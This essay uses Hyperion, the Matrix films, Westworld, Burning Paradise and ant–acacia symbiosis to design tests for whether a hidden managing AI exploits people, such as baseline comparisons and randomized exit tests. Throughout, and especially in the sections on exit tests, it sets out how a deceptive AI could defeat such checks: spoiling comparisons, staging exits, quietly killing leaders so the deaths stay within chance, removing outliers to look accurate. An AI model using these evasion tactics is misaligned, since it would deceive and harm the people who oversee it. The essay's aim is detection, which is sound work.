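The Ousters were much better evidence. They had no farcasters, but they did have weightless cities, comet farms and orbiting forests, according to descriptions that Marszalski quotes. They had used nanotechnology to adapt their bodies to space, and thought the Hegemony had reached a dead end by giving that technology up. Their success suggested that human invention could achieve a great deal without the Core's help, and that the Hegemony's stagnation was not simply a result of its age.

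Hegemony citizens could hardly use this evidence, because they regarded the Ousters as monsters. The Consul remarks that Ousters "no longer appear to be motivated by human logic", and this view was common even before the invasion. The Core then faked Ouster Swarms that seemed to confirm it, which turned the best available comparison to life inside the Core's system into an argument for staying there. Most citizens also got their news of the Ousters through networks that the Core ran. To learn what the Ousters were really like, they would have had to go by ship and meet them in person, as the Consul eventually does.

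## Whether people would do better without the machines

In *The Fall of Hyperion*, a Templar, a member of a religious order that reveres trees, asks about man and machine, "Which is a parasite on the other?" The Core supplied the farcasters and used people's brains for computing, so each lived off the other. To answer the question, the Templar would have to compare life in the Hegemony with the baseline of life without the Core, which nobody there has experienced.

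### How biologists tell partners from parasites

Biologists classify close relationships between species by their effect on fitness, which is roughly the number of surviving offspring an organism leaves. In a mutualism, both species gain. In a commensalism, one gains and the other is hardly affected, as when an egret follows a cow and eats the insects it stirs up. In parasitism, one gains and harms the other, as a tapeworm does to its host.

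A mutualism can have drawbacks for the species involved. Dejean, Orivel and colleagues (2013), in *Predation Success By A Plant-Ant Indirectly Favours The Growth And Fitness*, define it by the net benefit to each species. Palmer and Young, in *Integrating Ecological Complexity into Our Understanding of Ant-Plant Mutualisms*, add that this net benefit is measured over a whole lifetime and can change with the surroundings and the other species present.

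A short study can therefore mistake a partner for a parasite. Palmer (2010) examined an African acacia that hosts several species of ants during its life. One species stops the tree from reproducing, but a tree that hosts a series of species, including this one, can leave more offspring over its lifetime than a tree that hosts only the species that defends it best.

The obvious way to find out what a partner contributes is to take it away. In the 1960s the ecologist Daniel Janzen removed the ants from some bullhorn acacias in Mexico and left them on others. The trees without ants grew much more slowly and died more often, because they had no ants to protect them from leaf-eating insects and crowding plants.

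Other comparisons are harder to interpret. *Extrafloral-nectar-based partner manipulation in plant–ant relationships* (Grasso, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2015) describes African acacias whose leaves photosynthesised up to 30% faster when certain ants lived on them. These ants also eat the tree's shoots, so the increase was probably compensation for the damage rather than a benefit. Similarly, an economy might grow faster because people were replacing what an AI had taken from them.

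Removing one species can also change how the others interact. In 2008, Todd Palmer's team reported that Kenyan acacias fenced off from elephants and giraffes for ten years produced less food and shelter for their ants, because the trees had fewer animals to fend off. A different ant species that tolerates wood-boring beetles then spread, and the trees grew more slowly and died more often. Someone who saw only that result might have concluded that elephants are good for acacias, even though elephants eat them.

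Fitness is also a poor measure of how well people live. More than twenty billion chickens are alive today, so the species is very fit by this measure, but a hen in a battery cage lives badly. The crowded worlds of the Web would also pass the biologists' test easily. For people, the comparison has to be about welfare, which includes health, length of life and whatever else makes a life go well.

### Parasites in a computer

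Removal gives a much clearer answer in Tierra, a program that the ecologist Tom Ray created around 1990. Tierra simulates a computer in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory. Ray started it with a single 80-instruction ancestor, which measured its own length, reserved that much memory and copied itself there. Random copying errors produced variants, and when the memory filled up, Tierra deleted old or faulty programs.

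Programs of about 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the code for copying, so they copied themselves by finding and running that code in a neighbouring program. They could multiply quickly because they had little more than half as many instructions to copy as the ancestor. These short programs were parasites that could not reproduce without a host, whereas the ancestor reproduced perfectly well alone in the memory.

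The parasite harmed its host only by filling the memory with its own offspring. It did not damage the code it borrowed or use the host's processor time. Other programs then evolved that did take processor time. When a parasite tried to use their copying code, they captured its processor and used it to copy themselves. Ray (1995) lists several later steps, including immunity to parasites, ways around that immunity, and cheaters that lived off the programs that lived off the parasites.

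*The Rise of Endymion* traces the Core's descent to Tierra. If the Core's ancestors lived by using other programs' code and processors, its use of human brains looks like an inherited habit. A Hegemony official who knew this history would have had good reason to investigate the Core, but not enough to conclude that it was exploiting people, because a parasite's descendants can become partners. People could not live without the mitochondria that supply energy in their cells, and these descend from free-living bacteria that some biologists think first entered other cells as parasites.

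### Resurrection from the Core

The arrangement in the last two Hyperion novels is better for people in one respect, because the cruciform offers them something close to immortality. Believers usually come back to life three days after they die. The Church, which governs through an administration called the Pax, claims to have developed the cruciform itself.

The cruciform comes from the Core, which uses the brains of the people who carry one and kills people when it needs more processing power. Resurrection also draws energy from the Void Which Binds, a medium that links minds across space, and permanently damages it. Believers do not know about this damage, which also harms people who never accepted a cruciform.

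Without the cruciform, an individual believer would live once and die, which is the baseline for length of life. Someone who has already come back twice has gained a great deal of life, even if the Core was using their brain all along. The farcasters are different, because their sudden closure left people much worse off than if nobody had ever built them. Aenea, the heroine of these novels, gives her followers a communion that leaves them unable to carry a cruciform. This returns them roughly to the baseline as far as death is concerned.

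The Pax as a whole depends on the cruciform much more heavily. Its fastest ships kill everyone aboard on each journey, and the cruciforms then revive them. Without cruciforms, the ships would be useless for carrying people. The Pax also looks good compared with the period before it, because civilisation on many planets had collapsed when the farcasters closed. A historian who compared life under the Pax with those years would credit the Church, and so the Core, with a recovery that might have happened anyway.

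Death records could reveal the killings. Suppose about 5 million people normally die each year on a planet of 500 million. If the deaths were independent of one another, chance would typically move that total by about 2,200 in either direction, so 50,000 killings in one year would stand out clearly. Real deaths are not independent, because an epidemic or a shipwreck kills many people at once, so officials could find an innocent explanation for a bad year. A killer could also take the same number every year so that no year looked unusual, and the excess would then show up only in a comparison with similar people who had no cruciforms.

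### Why removal misleads

Suppose researchers could measure welfare on a scale from 0 to 100, and people score 80 with the AI and 30 just after someone switches it off. Whether the AI did any good at all depends on the baseline, even though the drop makes it seem to have been worth 50 points.

| | If the baseline is 70 | If the baseline is 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare with the AI | 80 | 80 |
| Welfare just after it goes | 30 | 30 |
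| Fall on removal | 50 | 50 |
| Effect of the AI (80 minus the baseline) | 10 points of benefit | 10 points of harm |
| Dependence (the baseline minus 30) | 40 | 60 |

The fall when the AI is removed is the sum of the AI's effect and people's dependence on it. It is 50 in both cases, 10 + 40 in the first and −10 + 60 in the second. Removing the AI measures only this sum, so it cannot distinguish a useful AI from a harmful one that people have come to rely on. An exploiter could take advantage of this by making people more dependent. If people forgot how to farm or fly ships, the fall would grow every year even though the AI was doing nothing more for them.

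Watching for longer after the removal helps. If people recover to 85 after thirty years, they can evidently live better without the AI than they did with it. But 85 may be above the baseline if they are using knowledge the AI left behind. They may also recover to only 60 because the AI used up something they cannot replace, such as a planet.

Removing an AI that has harmed people may itself harm them. Suppose welfare is 80 under the AI and the baseline without it is 90. After the switch-off, welfare falls to 30, then rises by 3 points a year until it reaches 90. People would be worse off than under the AI for almost seventeen years, and their gains would not make up for their losses until sixty years after the switch-off. Someone aged forty at the switch-off would probably be worse off overall, though their grandchildren would benefit.

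### The acacia's nectar

Some Central American acacias use their nectar to keep ants dependent on them. The trees provide hollow thorns to nest in, nectar for the workers and small protein-rich bodies for the larvae, and the ants attack animals and plants that threaten the tree. Adult workers of the ant *Pseudomyrmex ferrugineus* have no working invertase, the enzyme ants need to digest sucrose. Most sweet foods contain sucrose, but acacia nectar doesn't, so the workers can digest it.

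At first this looked like ordinary specialisation by the ants. But in 2008 Martin Heil, a biologist in Mexico, found that the larvae have working invertase and lose it only as adults (Yong, 2013, *Trees Trap Ants Into Sweet Servitude*). He suspected that the tree was responsible, and *Partner manipulation stabilises a horizontally transmitted mutualism* (2014) reports the resulting experiments. When Heil's team mixed fluid from the ants' guts with chitinase, a common protein in the nectar, the invertase quickly stopped working. This happened even in fluid without cells, so the chitinase probably acts on the invertase directly, though the biochemists Heil consulted knew of no way that one of these enzymes could block the other.

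The science journalist Barthélémy (2013) reports that young worker ants given sucrose first could digest it, while those given nectar first later refused sugar water. In nature, nearly all of them start with nectar, because it is the nearest food or because their nest-mates feed it to them. Heil compares the tree to a dairy that sells lactose-free milk with an additive that leaves its customers unable to digest any other milk.

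If an experiment took the tree's nectar away from adult worker ants and left them only sucrose, they would starve, and an observer might wrongly conclude that they had always needed the nectar. Workers that ate sucrose first show that the nectar itself creates the need, so they are the baseline for digestion.

They are not a baseline for the ants' whole lives, though. Grasso and colleagues call the change a disadvantage for an ant that might return to living freely. They also write that the ants can no longer digest any other food, which is too strong because the experiments concern sucrose. An ant away from the tree would also lose its nest and its larvae's food, and *Host Plant Use by Competing Acacia-Ants* reports that nobody has found these ants nesting anywhere else. Heil's team showed that the tree makes its ants dependent, but did not measure whether the ants would leave more offspring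 without it. Barthélémy's description of a real but forced symbiosis fits the evidence better than Yong's headline about servitude.

Manipulation may even help sustain a mutualism. *A symbiotic aphid selfishly manipulates attending ants via dopamine in honeydew* discusses the possibility that two species that selfishly manipulate each other can both gain more from the relationship. Some ants live on acacias without defending them, and these ants still produce invertase when they eat sucrose, so the tree has less control over them than over the ants that defend it.

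To apply Heil's method to an AI, investigators would look for people who have not yet been exposed to it. They could compare children who grew up with neural implants and children who grew up without them. They could also study planets that joined a network at different times, to see whether welfare rose when each one joined and whether people there lost skills afterwards. Choosing by lottery which planets joined first would make the comparison fairer, because the network might otherwise have started with the richest. Reducing the AI's role gradually would be safer than switching it off. *Enough is enough* describes an acacia experiment of this kind, in which researchers varied the number of ants on each tree.

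A clever deceiver could spoil each of these comparisons. It could choose promising planets for its network and take credit for their success. It could quietly make life harder for everyone outside, as the Core did when it turned the Hegemony against the Ousters. If it expected a gradual reduction, it could cause a few disasters at the first step. It could even exploit people while leaving them a little better off than they would have been alone, and so might pass the baseline test, just as a farmer might who protects sheep from wolves but later sends them to slaughter.

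### A century of managed peace

All these comparisons need people the AI has not reached. Robert Charles Wilson's novel *Burning Paradise* (2013) describes a world with no such people. Its hidden manager is an alien organism rather than a human-made AI, but the problem is the same.

The novel takes place around 2014, in a world celebrating a century of peace. The First World War ended in 1914, the year it began. The Great Depression and the Second World War never happened, and according to a review in the online magazine Reactor, racial segregation in the United States ended in the 1930s. Technology has advanced more slowly than in our world. Computers are primitive, jet airliners are new, and there is no space programme.

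This peace is the work of the hypercolony, a vast number of tiny organisms that surround the Earth in the layer of the atmosphere that reflects radio signals. Since the early days of radio it has altered messages as they pass through, for example by removing a threat or softening a news report. It also makes "sims", which look human but have no minds of their own. In 2007 sims murdered most members of the Correspondence Society, a group of scholars who had discovered the hypercolony. The heroine, Cassie, lost her parents in the attack.

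The hypercolony wants peace because it needs human industry to reproduce. *A Sweet Theorem of a Book* (Clute, 2013) quotes a sim's explanation that peace makes prosperity general, and that useful technologies then arise which the hypercolony exploits. *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Robert Charles Wilson* (Wolfe, 2013) notes that it also suppresses some technologies, including rocketry. So it steers people and takes something from them, but nearly all of them live well. *Burning Paradise by Robert Charles Wilson* (Fantasy Literature) says the hypercolony's drive to survive makes it seem symbiotic, but that it would be a mistake to think it benevolent.

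The survivors have to decide whether to destroy the hypercolony. The Kirkus review of *Burning Paradise* describes Werner Beck, a rich member of the Society, who has planned to do so for years. His side has a strong case. The hypercolony has murdered people for what they knew and will presumably do so again. Nobody agreed to be managed by it, and humanity cannot choose its own future while the hypercolony edits people's conversations. Its interest in human welfare also lasts only as long as people are useful to it.

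The other side can point to a hundred years without a major war. The Publishers Weekly review of *Burning Paradise* (2013) says the characters must consider what the hypercolony has done for humankind as well as to it. A StoryGraph reader argues that destroying it would release old hatreds, kill millions and make human extinction more likely. The reader also complains that the characters act out of disgust and a desire for revenge, without working out whether their choice is justified. A Goodreads reviewer similarly asks how revenge could matter more than the fate of the world.

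An apparent ally complicates the decision. One sim tells Cassie's uncle Ethan that it belongs to a different organism, a parasite that has infected the hypercolony, and asks for his help. That organism may be the hypercolony's enemy, but this does not make it a friend to humans. In Tierra, the programs that captured parasites used them to copy themselves.

As another Goodreads reviewer points out, nobody in the novel knows how the twentieth century would have gone without interference. Wilson's readers can compare the novel's century with their own, in which two world wars killed roughly 90 million people. Those deaths are powerful evidence in the hypercolony's favor, but readers would also have to weigh the harm from slower progress, which could be large if medicine fell behind too. The Goodreads reviewer thinks Wilson underestimates how much wars drove invention and how closely inventions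 depend on one another.

Real history is also only one way an unmanaged century could have gone, since another might have avoided war in 1914 or included a nuclear war in 1962. On the earlier scale, suppose people without a manager would have had a 75% chance of reaching 90 and a 25% chance of falling to 40. Their average would be 77.5, slightly below the 80 they have under management. People would then do better on average with the hypercolony, even though they would have done better without it in three cases out of four. If the chance of disaster were 15% instead of 25%, the average without the hypercolony would rise to 82.5 and people would do better without it, but nobody in the novel could estimate the chance precisely enough to tell which case applied.

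At the end of the novel, the hypercolony dies and conflict begins to return. Clute sees humanity starting again on its way to disaster. Orzel (2014), in *Burning Paradise by Robert Charles Wilson*, finds the ending more optimistic than expected but is not sure the story justifies that optimism. New wars would not prove that people had always needed a manager, because some of the violence could come from their dependence on the hypercolony. For a century it had removed the worst threats from diplomats' messages, so they had little practice in dealing with them.

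The peace may have been temporary in any case. In Clute's account, the hypercolony dies as most insects do, after sending its seed into the galaxy. If so, sparing it could have delayed the return of war only until it finished reproducing.

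## What happens to people who refuse or leave

An AI that secretly uses people has no reason to stop them while they do what it wants. When someone refuses or tries to leave, it must either intervene or lose something. Refusals are therefore much more informative than obedience, unless the AI arranged them.

### The intervener who does nothing

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, describes a man who controls someone else's choice without doing anything. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his involvement, so he waits until Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to choose something else, Black uses a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain to make him do what Black wants. If Jones chooses the action for his own reasons, Black does nothing, and everything happens as it would have without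 Black.

Black can do this because a visible sign reveals what Jones is about to choose. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face has always twitched when he was about to choose one option and never when he was about to choose the other. In a footnote, he invites sceptical readers to replace Black with a machine programmed to do the same.

Frankfurt was writing about blame, when most philosophers accepted that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. Jones could not have done otherwise, but it seems unreasonable to excuse him because of another man who did nothing. Frankfurt concluded that inability excuses people only when it is the sole reason they acted. He still granted that Jones's action was "not up to him".

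Control and freedom look alike while people comply. Suppose 1,000 people each make a decision that an AI cares about, and 990 of them would choose what it wants without interference. Only the other ten decisions could reveal that the AI is prepared to intervene. A researcher who interviewed 50 of the 1,000 at random would have about a 60% chance of missing all ten, and any of the ten she did interview might sincerely say they had changed their minds.

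*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a reply to Frankfurt, called the "flicker of freedom", that focuses on the twitch. Jones could have avoided giving this sign, which triggers Black, so he still has a slight alternative. This is not a very convincing defence of the old principle, since Jones hardly decides to make an involuntary twitch. Other critics object to the argument itself. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* comes from a compatibilist, someone who thinks people can be free even if earlier events determine everything they do, but it still calls Frankfurt's defence of that view a bad one.

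The flicker is useful for detection whoever is right about blame. Black has to see this sign before he can act on it, so an AI ready to correct billions of decisions would have to watch billions of people closely, and investigators could look for that surveillance. People could also fake the sign. If Jones learned to twitch on purpose, Black might intervene needlessly and expose himself. But Frankfurt describes Black as an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide, and a very capable AI would probably recognise a bluff.

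### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that Jones is unfree even while Black does nothing. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in another person's choices. Interference is arbitrary if whoever interferes can do so at will, without having to consider the interests of the person affected. A slave whose kind master never gives orders is still a slave, because the master could start giving them at any time and the slave could do nothing about it.

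Pettit later supported this by building on an argument from Isaiah Berlin. Berlin had pointed out that prisoners don't become free by learning to want to stay in their cells. Pettit adds that they don't become free by charming the jailer into leaving the door unlocked either, because in both cases they have adapted to someone else's power instead of escaping it.

The main objection is that a power nobody will ever use doesn't make anyone less free. The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer imagines a giant so much stronger and cleverer than his neighbours that he could easily rule them. He has no wish to, and goes off to live alone. Kramer thinks the neighbours lose hardly any freedom. On this view, people's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere with them, and most slaves are unfree because their masters are very likely to interfere.

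Kramer's giant closely resembles an AI that practises non-interference. On Pettit's account, the giant dominates his neighbours, as would any AI powerful enough to overrule people at will, so the account cannot distinguish an honest AI from an exploiter. Kramer also seems right that the giant wrongs nobody by being strong. But the neighbours would have to guess the giant's character, which Kramer can simply stipulate. If they cannot tell a one-in-a-million chance of attack from a one-in-ten chance, they have good reason to want some control over him. Pettit's remedy is to give people control over the power they live under, as courts and elections do with governments. This would protect the neighbours without their having to know the giant's intentions, though it is hard to see how they would impose it on him.

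### The exit that the machines built

In *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), the Architect, the program that designed the Matrix, tells Neo that the machines also planned Zion, the city whose inhabitants have left the simulation and are fighting it. In the first film, Zion had looked like proof that people can refuse the machines.

The Architect's first Matrix was a paradise, and the humans in it rejected it. His second had the violence and misery of human history, and it also failed. Another program, created to study the human mind, then found that people would accept the simulation if they had a choice. English 738T (2015), a university course website, quotes the Architect as saying that "Nearly 99.9%" of test subjects accepted it, even if they were aware of the choice only "at a near unconscious level". The Matrix 101, a fan guide, says over 99%.

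If the Matrix holds five billion people, a refusal rate of 0.1% means five million refusers, and 1% means fifty million. Zion has about 250,000 inhabitants, some of them born there, so even at the lower rate no more than one refuser in twenty has reached Zion.

The few who do leave could still threaten the system if they multiplied, so the machines repeat the following cycle.

1. People who reject the Matrix escape to Zion, where they believe they are free.
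2. A prophecy promises them that a person with special powers, the One, will end the war.
3. The rebels find the One, train him and help him reach the Source, the machines' central computer.
4. The machines attack Zion and kill everyone there.
5. The One enters the Source, which restarts the Matrix, and chooses 23 people to found a new Zion.
6. The founders know nothing of the earlier cities, and the prophecy starts again.

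In *The Matrix Reloaded*, Neo is the sixth One. The Architect tells him that the machines have become "exceedingly efficient" at destroying Zion (IMDb). Neo's powers come from an anomaly that the Architect has never managed to remove but calls "not unexpected, and thus not beyond a measure of control" (Movie Mistakes).

The rebels could have suspected from their own numbers that the machines were letting people leave. Screen Rant gives the founders as seven men and sixteen women, and a cycle lasts about a century. Even if their descendants increased by 4% a year, which very few countries have kept up for long, they would number only about 1,200 after a hundred years. Nearly everyone in Zion must therefore have come from the Matrix or descend from people who did. At a more ordinary growth rate of 2%, the rebels would have had to bring out about 800 people every year. The machines could hardly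 have missed this. When Neo wakes in his pod in the first film, a machine unplugs him and drops him down a drain, where Morpheus's crew picks him up. The loss is trivial for the machines, at about one captive in six million each year.

The Architect ends by offering Neo two doors. One leads to the Source and a new Zion. The other leads back to Trinity, who is about to die, and the Architect warns that taking it will crash the Matrix and kill everyone connected to it. The machines will destroy the present Zion whichever door he takes. Neo goes back for Trinity, although every earlier One chose the Source, according to Screen Rant.

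The Architect sees this coming. In the dialogue collected in MovieQuotesandMore's *Best Quotes from The Matrix Movies*, he detects "the chemical precursors" of the emotion that will decide Neo's choice. Unlike Black, he sees the warning sign and lets the choice go ahead. Perhaps he has no way to prevent it, or perhaps five successes have persuaded him that he doesn't need one.

Neo cannot check most of what the Architect tells him. The Architect has a reason to lie, because a rebel who believes that rebellion is part of the plan may give up, and one who believes that only the Source can save humanity will go there. The Matrix 101 overlooks this motive when it dismisses the possibility that he is lying on the grounds that he has no reason to mislead Neo. The attack on Zion that he predicts does happen, which supports his account. The fatal crash he predicts doesn't happen, although that may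 be because Neo makes a bargain with the machines first.

### The Oracle's part

In the Matrix films, the rebels get the prophecy from the Oracle, a program that looks like a kindly woman. She had also helped design the exit by discovering that people needed a choice. She then advised the people who used it, so she was well placed to steer them.

The Oracle steers people largely by making predictions. When she first meets Neo, she tells him not to worry about the vase, and he knocks it over as he turns to look for it. She then asks whether he would have broken it if she had kept quiet. She also tells Trinity that she will fall in love with the One. Trinity later takes her love for Neo as proof of who he is, and Neo's love for her leads him to refuse the Source.

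By then the Oracle is trying to end the cycle she helped to create. In *The Matrix Revolutions* (2003), a rogue program called Smith overruns the Matrix and endangers the machines too. Neo offers to stop him in return for peace, and dies doing so. Afterwards the Architect tells the Oracle that she has played "a very dangerous game". She then makes him promise to free everyone who wants to leave.

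A rebel could not have told from the Oracle's manner whether she was serving the scheme or undermining it at any given time. She was friendly throughout, and much of her advice came true. When Morpheus asks how she can expect him to believe her, she tells him to "make up your own damn mind", which is honest but doesn't help him. The result of her plan is much better evidence, because earlier cycles did the machines very little harm, while the truce led to the power shortage that set them fighting one another.

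### What the Analyst changes

In *The Matrix Resurrections* (2021), set sixty years later, a program called the Analyst has replaced the Architect and rebuilt the Matrix. He had the machines revive Neo and Trinity, hid their memories, and kept them near each other but apart, because their longing increases the power supply.

When people refused the simulation, the Architect moved them to a place where he could manage them. The Analyst keeps them in the simulation and treats refusal as an illness. Neo half remembers his earlier life, so the Analyst poses as his therapist, explains the memories as symptoms and prescribes blue pills. Neo has turned the memories into a successful series of video games, so anyone who claims that the world is a simulation seems to be describing a game. Bugs, the rebel captain who finds Neo, complains that the machines made his story trivial.

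The Analyst relies on people's feelings, which he calls "so much easier to control than facts" in a line Game Rant quotes. People under the Architect needed a choice, however faint, but those under the Analyst don't look for one because they are too busy wanting what they lack and fearing the loss of what they have.

In *The Matrix Resurrections*, the Analyst finally agrees to let Trinity decide whether to leave, and Neo agrees to return to his pod if he cannot persuade her. When she chooses to leave, the Analyst tries to kill her. Until then, an observer would have seen a captor respecting a captive's wishes. An offer of exit that nobody has taken up is very weak evidence that people are free to leave, because an exploiter can make it without giving anything up and withdraw it when somebody accepts.

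### Rehoboam and the outliers

In the third season of the television series *Westworld* (2020), a data company called Incite owns an AI named Rehoboam. It predicts the course of each person's life and uses the predictions to decide what opportunities that person gets. People who don't fit have no way to leave this system. Rehoboam's managers call people it cannot predict or control "outliers" and remove them from society.

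The android Dolores shows Caleb, a former soldier who works in construction, Rehoboam's prediction that he will kill himself in ten to twelve years. The system denies him a better job or a family on the grounds that they would be wasted on him, and a life without either makes suicide more likely. Caleb has always assumed that he was unlucky or not good enough. Dolores later sends everyone in the world their own prediction, and riots follow.

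Incite sends outliers to centres that try to recondition them with drugs and altered memories, and puts those who don't respond into cold storage. Caleb finds out that he was once an outlier. After his treatment, he took jobs from an app for petty criminals, and some of those jobs were to capture other outliers.

Removing outliers also makes Rehoboam look more accurate. Suppose it predicts 950 lives out of 1,000 correctly, and Incite removes 40 of the 50 people it got wrong. Anyone who checked the remaining 960 would find it right about 99% of the time instead of 95%. An auditor should therefore ask what happened to everyone in the original group.

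A society with no visible refusers should arouse suspicion, because almost everything has some people who refuse it. About 400,000 Amish people in North America live without mains electricity or cars of their own, and power companies do not punish them for it. If nobody lived without an AI's services, investigators would need to find out whether the services were so good that nobody refused them or whether something had happened to the people who did.

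### Designing a better exit test

Zion was poor evidence of freedom because the machines had provided it, had influenced who went there and lost almost nothing by it. A better test would use refusals that meet four conditions: the AI did not offer the option to refuse, it did not select the people who refused, it loses something when they refuse, and they do not attack it. The table compares the stories on the first three conditions.

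| Who refused | Did the AI offer the exit? | Who chose the people? | What did it cost the AI? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who left for Zion | Yes | The One picked the founders, and rebels following the prophecy freed others | Very little | The machines destroyed the city five times |
| People who left after the truce | Only after Neo bargained for it | Anyone who wanted to go could leave | A serious power shortage | Some machines attacked Zion and others defended the humans |
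| Trinity | Yes, as a wager | Neo and the Analyst | Half of the pair that boosted his power supply | The Analyst tried to kill her |
| Rehoboam's outliers | No | Nobody, since they simply did not fit | Accuracy and control | Incite reconditioned or froze them |
| The Ousters in the Hyperion novels | No | Their own ancestors | Brains it could not use, and an example to others | The Core urged the Hegemony to exterminate them |

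Letting people leave after the truce is the best evidence of good faith in the table, because it required a large sacrifice and at least some of the machines honoured the agreement. It is not evidence that the machines that attacked were acting in good faith.

Investigators could keep the AI from choosing who leaves by drawing names from the whole population with ordinary dice and paying those who agree to live without the AI for a few years. Relying on volunteers alone would be riskier. In The Matrix, Morpheus's crew looks for people who already feel that something is wrong with the world, and an AI could produce that feeling in the people it was willing to lose. Those who leave should also plan their own route and use ships and tools that the AI did not make.

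The test works only if enough people leave to matter to an exploiter. An exploiter with five billion captives could release a few thousand to appear generous. Investigators could begin with 0.1% of the population leaving, then try 1%, 5% and 20%. An honest AI should respond in much the same way at every stage, while an exploiter would at some point have to obstruct people or accept a real loss. In *Resurrections*, the trouble starts only after many people have left. Raising the share slowly would give people time to notice a change in the AI's behaviour, but it would also give the AI time to prepare.

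A clever deceiver would avoid open retaliation and let the leavers suffer accidents, debts and crop failures. Drawing lots to decide who leaves this year and who waits would allow a fair comparison between the two groups. If 1,000 people leave, 1,000 wait, and the normal death rate is 1% a year, each group should lose about ten people. Chance could easily explain fifteen deaths among the leavers, but it would be hard to explain thirty that way. An AI could therefore kill a handful of leaders without the deaths standing out in the figures. Even thirty deaths might only mean that the leavers lacked farming skills.

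The AI could also tempt people back. Some would return voluntarily, as Cypher, one of Morpheus's crew, tries to do in *The Matrix*, so investigators would have to find out whether the AI had deliberately made life outside worse.

### Could the AI have planned for the exit?

If people take their bodies, brains and labour out of an exploiting AI's reach, the AI loses them even if it predicted the exit. The requirement that an exit make the AI lose something is therefore meant to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent AI would have foreseen any exit people could devise, just as the Architect had a place ready for the One. The requirement works as long as people have some idea of what the AI wants.

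The objection is harder to answer if the AI could have faked the whole exit. The Matrix 101 describes a fan theory that Zion is itself a second simulation. Its supporters point out that Smith, a program, takes over a man's body in the supposedly real world, and that Neo uses his mind to stop the machines' hunter robots there. The site prefers other explanations, partly because the theory "just doesn't feel right". No escape could disprove the theory, since any escape might lead to another simulation.

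The possibility of staged exits weakens this test, as some invented figures show. Suppose an exit that involves a serious loss succeeds nine times in ten if the AI is honest and two times in ten if it is an exploiter. One success gives a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of honesty, and three independent successes give about 91. Now suppose there is a one in ten chance that an exploiter could make staged exits indistinguishable from exits under an honest AI. Three successes then give a ratio of only about 9, and further successes could never raise it above 10. After a few successful exits, people would learn more by checking whether the outside is real than by sending more people there.

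### When an honest AI would fight back

The other objection is that an honest AI might also use force against people who reject it. In *The Animatrix*, humans blockade and bomb the machines' nation before the machines conquer them. Even an AI that had never exploited anyone might defend itself against bombs, so a violent response to an attack is weak evidence of exploitation. The people in the test should therefore withdraw only their bodies, their work and their own property, and should not interfere with the AI's property, such as its power stations.

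An honest AI might reasonably stop serving people who leave, as a telephone company does when a customer cancels. But if the AI supplies their air, stopping without warning would kill them, so a well-meaning AI would give them time to build a replacement. It might also worry about leavers who were buying weapons. Investigators could ask it to publish in advance what it would regard as an attack and how it would respond, then compare this with what it did. If the list of attacks included leaving, or telling others how to leave, that would suggest people were not free to go, even if no one had tried yet.

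A deceiver could still get round this by turning peaceful refusers into attackers. The Core did so when it provoked a Hegemony planet into attacking the Ousters, who then seemed to be the aggressors. The prophecy in *The Matrix* has a similar effect. It promises the rebels victory, so many people who might have been content to live quietly underground go back into the simulation to fight, which gives the machines an excuse to destroy their city. If refusers keep ending up at war with an AI, investigators should find out who first suggested fighting.

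## How people inside could find out

The exit test needs thousands of people who are willing to leave. Those who stay can also look for evidence, but an AI that exploits them may control what they see. The discoveries in these stories come from physical traces, outsiders, insiders who talk, and anomalies (events that should not happen if the world is as people believe). A useful question about each discovery is whether the AI could have prevented or faked it.

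### The invaders' bodies

In *The Fall of Hyperion*, the Core stages an invasion of the Web and lets the Ousters take the blame. According to SuperSummary, Admiral William Ajunta Lee gets a message out even though the invaders destroy his task force. His crew had captured the bodies of supposed Ousters, which destroyed themselves just like the bodies of cybrids, the Core's artificial people.

The Core presumably designed the bodies this way so that nobody could examine them, but the method itself pointed to the Core. The Ousters might have planted the bodies instead. They alter their own bodies, so they could have copied the method, and they would have been glad to see the Hegemony turn on the Core.

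The Consul then reached the Ousters by ship, and they told him that a single Swarm had attacked Hyperion and that the Core had carried out the rest of the invasion. According to Publishers Weekly's *Fall of Hyperion*, the Ousters had "disdained dependency on the AIs", so the Core had little influence over what they said. But they were at war with the Hegemony and would have denied the other attacks even if they were guilty. Their denial mattered mainly because it agreed with Lee's report.

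In Dan Simmons's Hyperion Cantos, Ummon, an AI insider, told Brawne Lamia about the Core's crimes and confirmed to Joseph Severn, one of the Keats cybrids, that the Core lived inside the farcaster network. Severn passed this on to Meina Gladstone in a dream before he died. A Goodreads reviewer complains that the later novels dismiss Ummon's words as "a lie". An insider with his own aims can mix true statements with false ones, so each claim in a confession needs to be checked separately.

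Gladstone got her best evidence too late to help her decide. When she destroyed the farcasters, the invading forces everywhere except Hyperion stopped, and their ships turned out to be empty. Real Ouster crews would have fought on. By then, millions of people had died in transit. Closing the portals in one threatened system and watching the ships there might have given her similar evidence with fewer deaths, though it would have warned the Core.

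### The repeated cat

In *The Matrix*, Neo sees a black cat stop in a hallway and shake itself, and then sees what looks like the same cat do it again. When he mentions déjà vu, his companions are alarmed. According to the Motion Picture Association's *New “The Matrix Resurrections” Teaser Explores Dangerous Déjà Vu*, Trinity teaches him that déjà vu is a glitch in the Matrix. It happens when the machines change something, and this time, according to the blog nik.art, they have trapped the crew in the building.

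An ordinary person inside the Matrix could learn almost nothing from déjà vu. Most people have had it, and it has a good innocent explanation. Scientific American describes researchers producing it in the laboratory, for example by giving a virtual scene the same layout as one participants had already walked through. Neo isn't sure that he saw the same cat. A film of the hallway would be much better evidence, as would a diary showing that déjà vu usually came just before a building changed.

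In *The Matrix Resurrections*, a subtler clue is a contradiction in the order of events. The Analyst, who poses as Neo's therapist, owns a black cat, and a black cat also appears in Neo's video games. The Analyst tells Neo that the therapy began after Neo tried to jump off a building. But Screen Rant points out that the flashback places this at a party for the games' success, so Neo must have designed the games before he met the therapist or the cat. A contradiction like this is more useful than a strange feeling because Neo could check the dates, although people also misremember dates in ordinary life.

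### *Simulacron-3*

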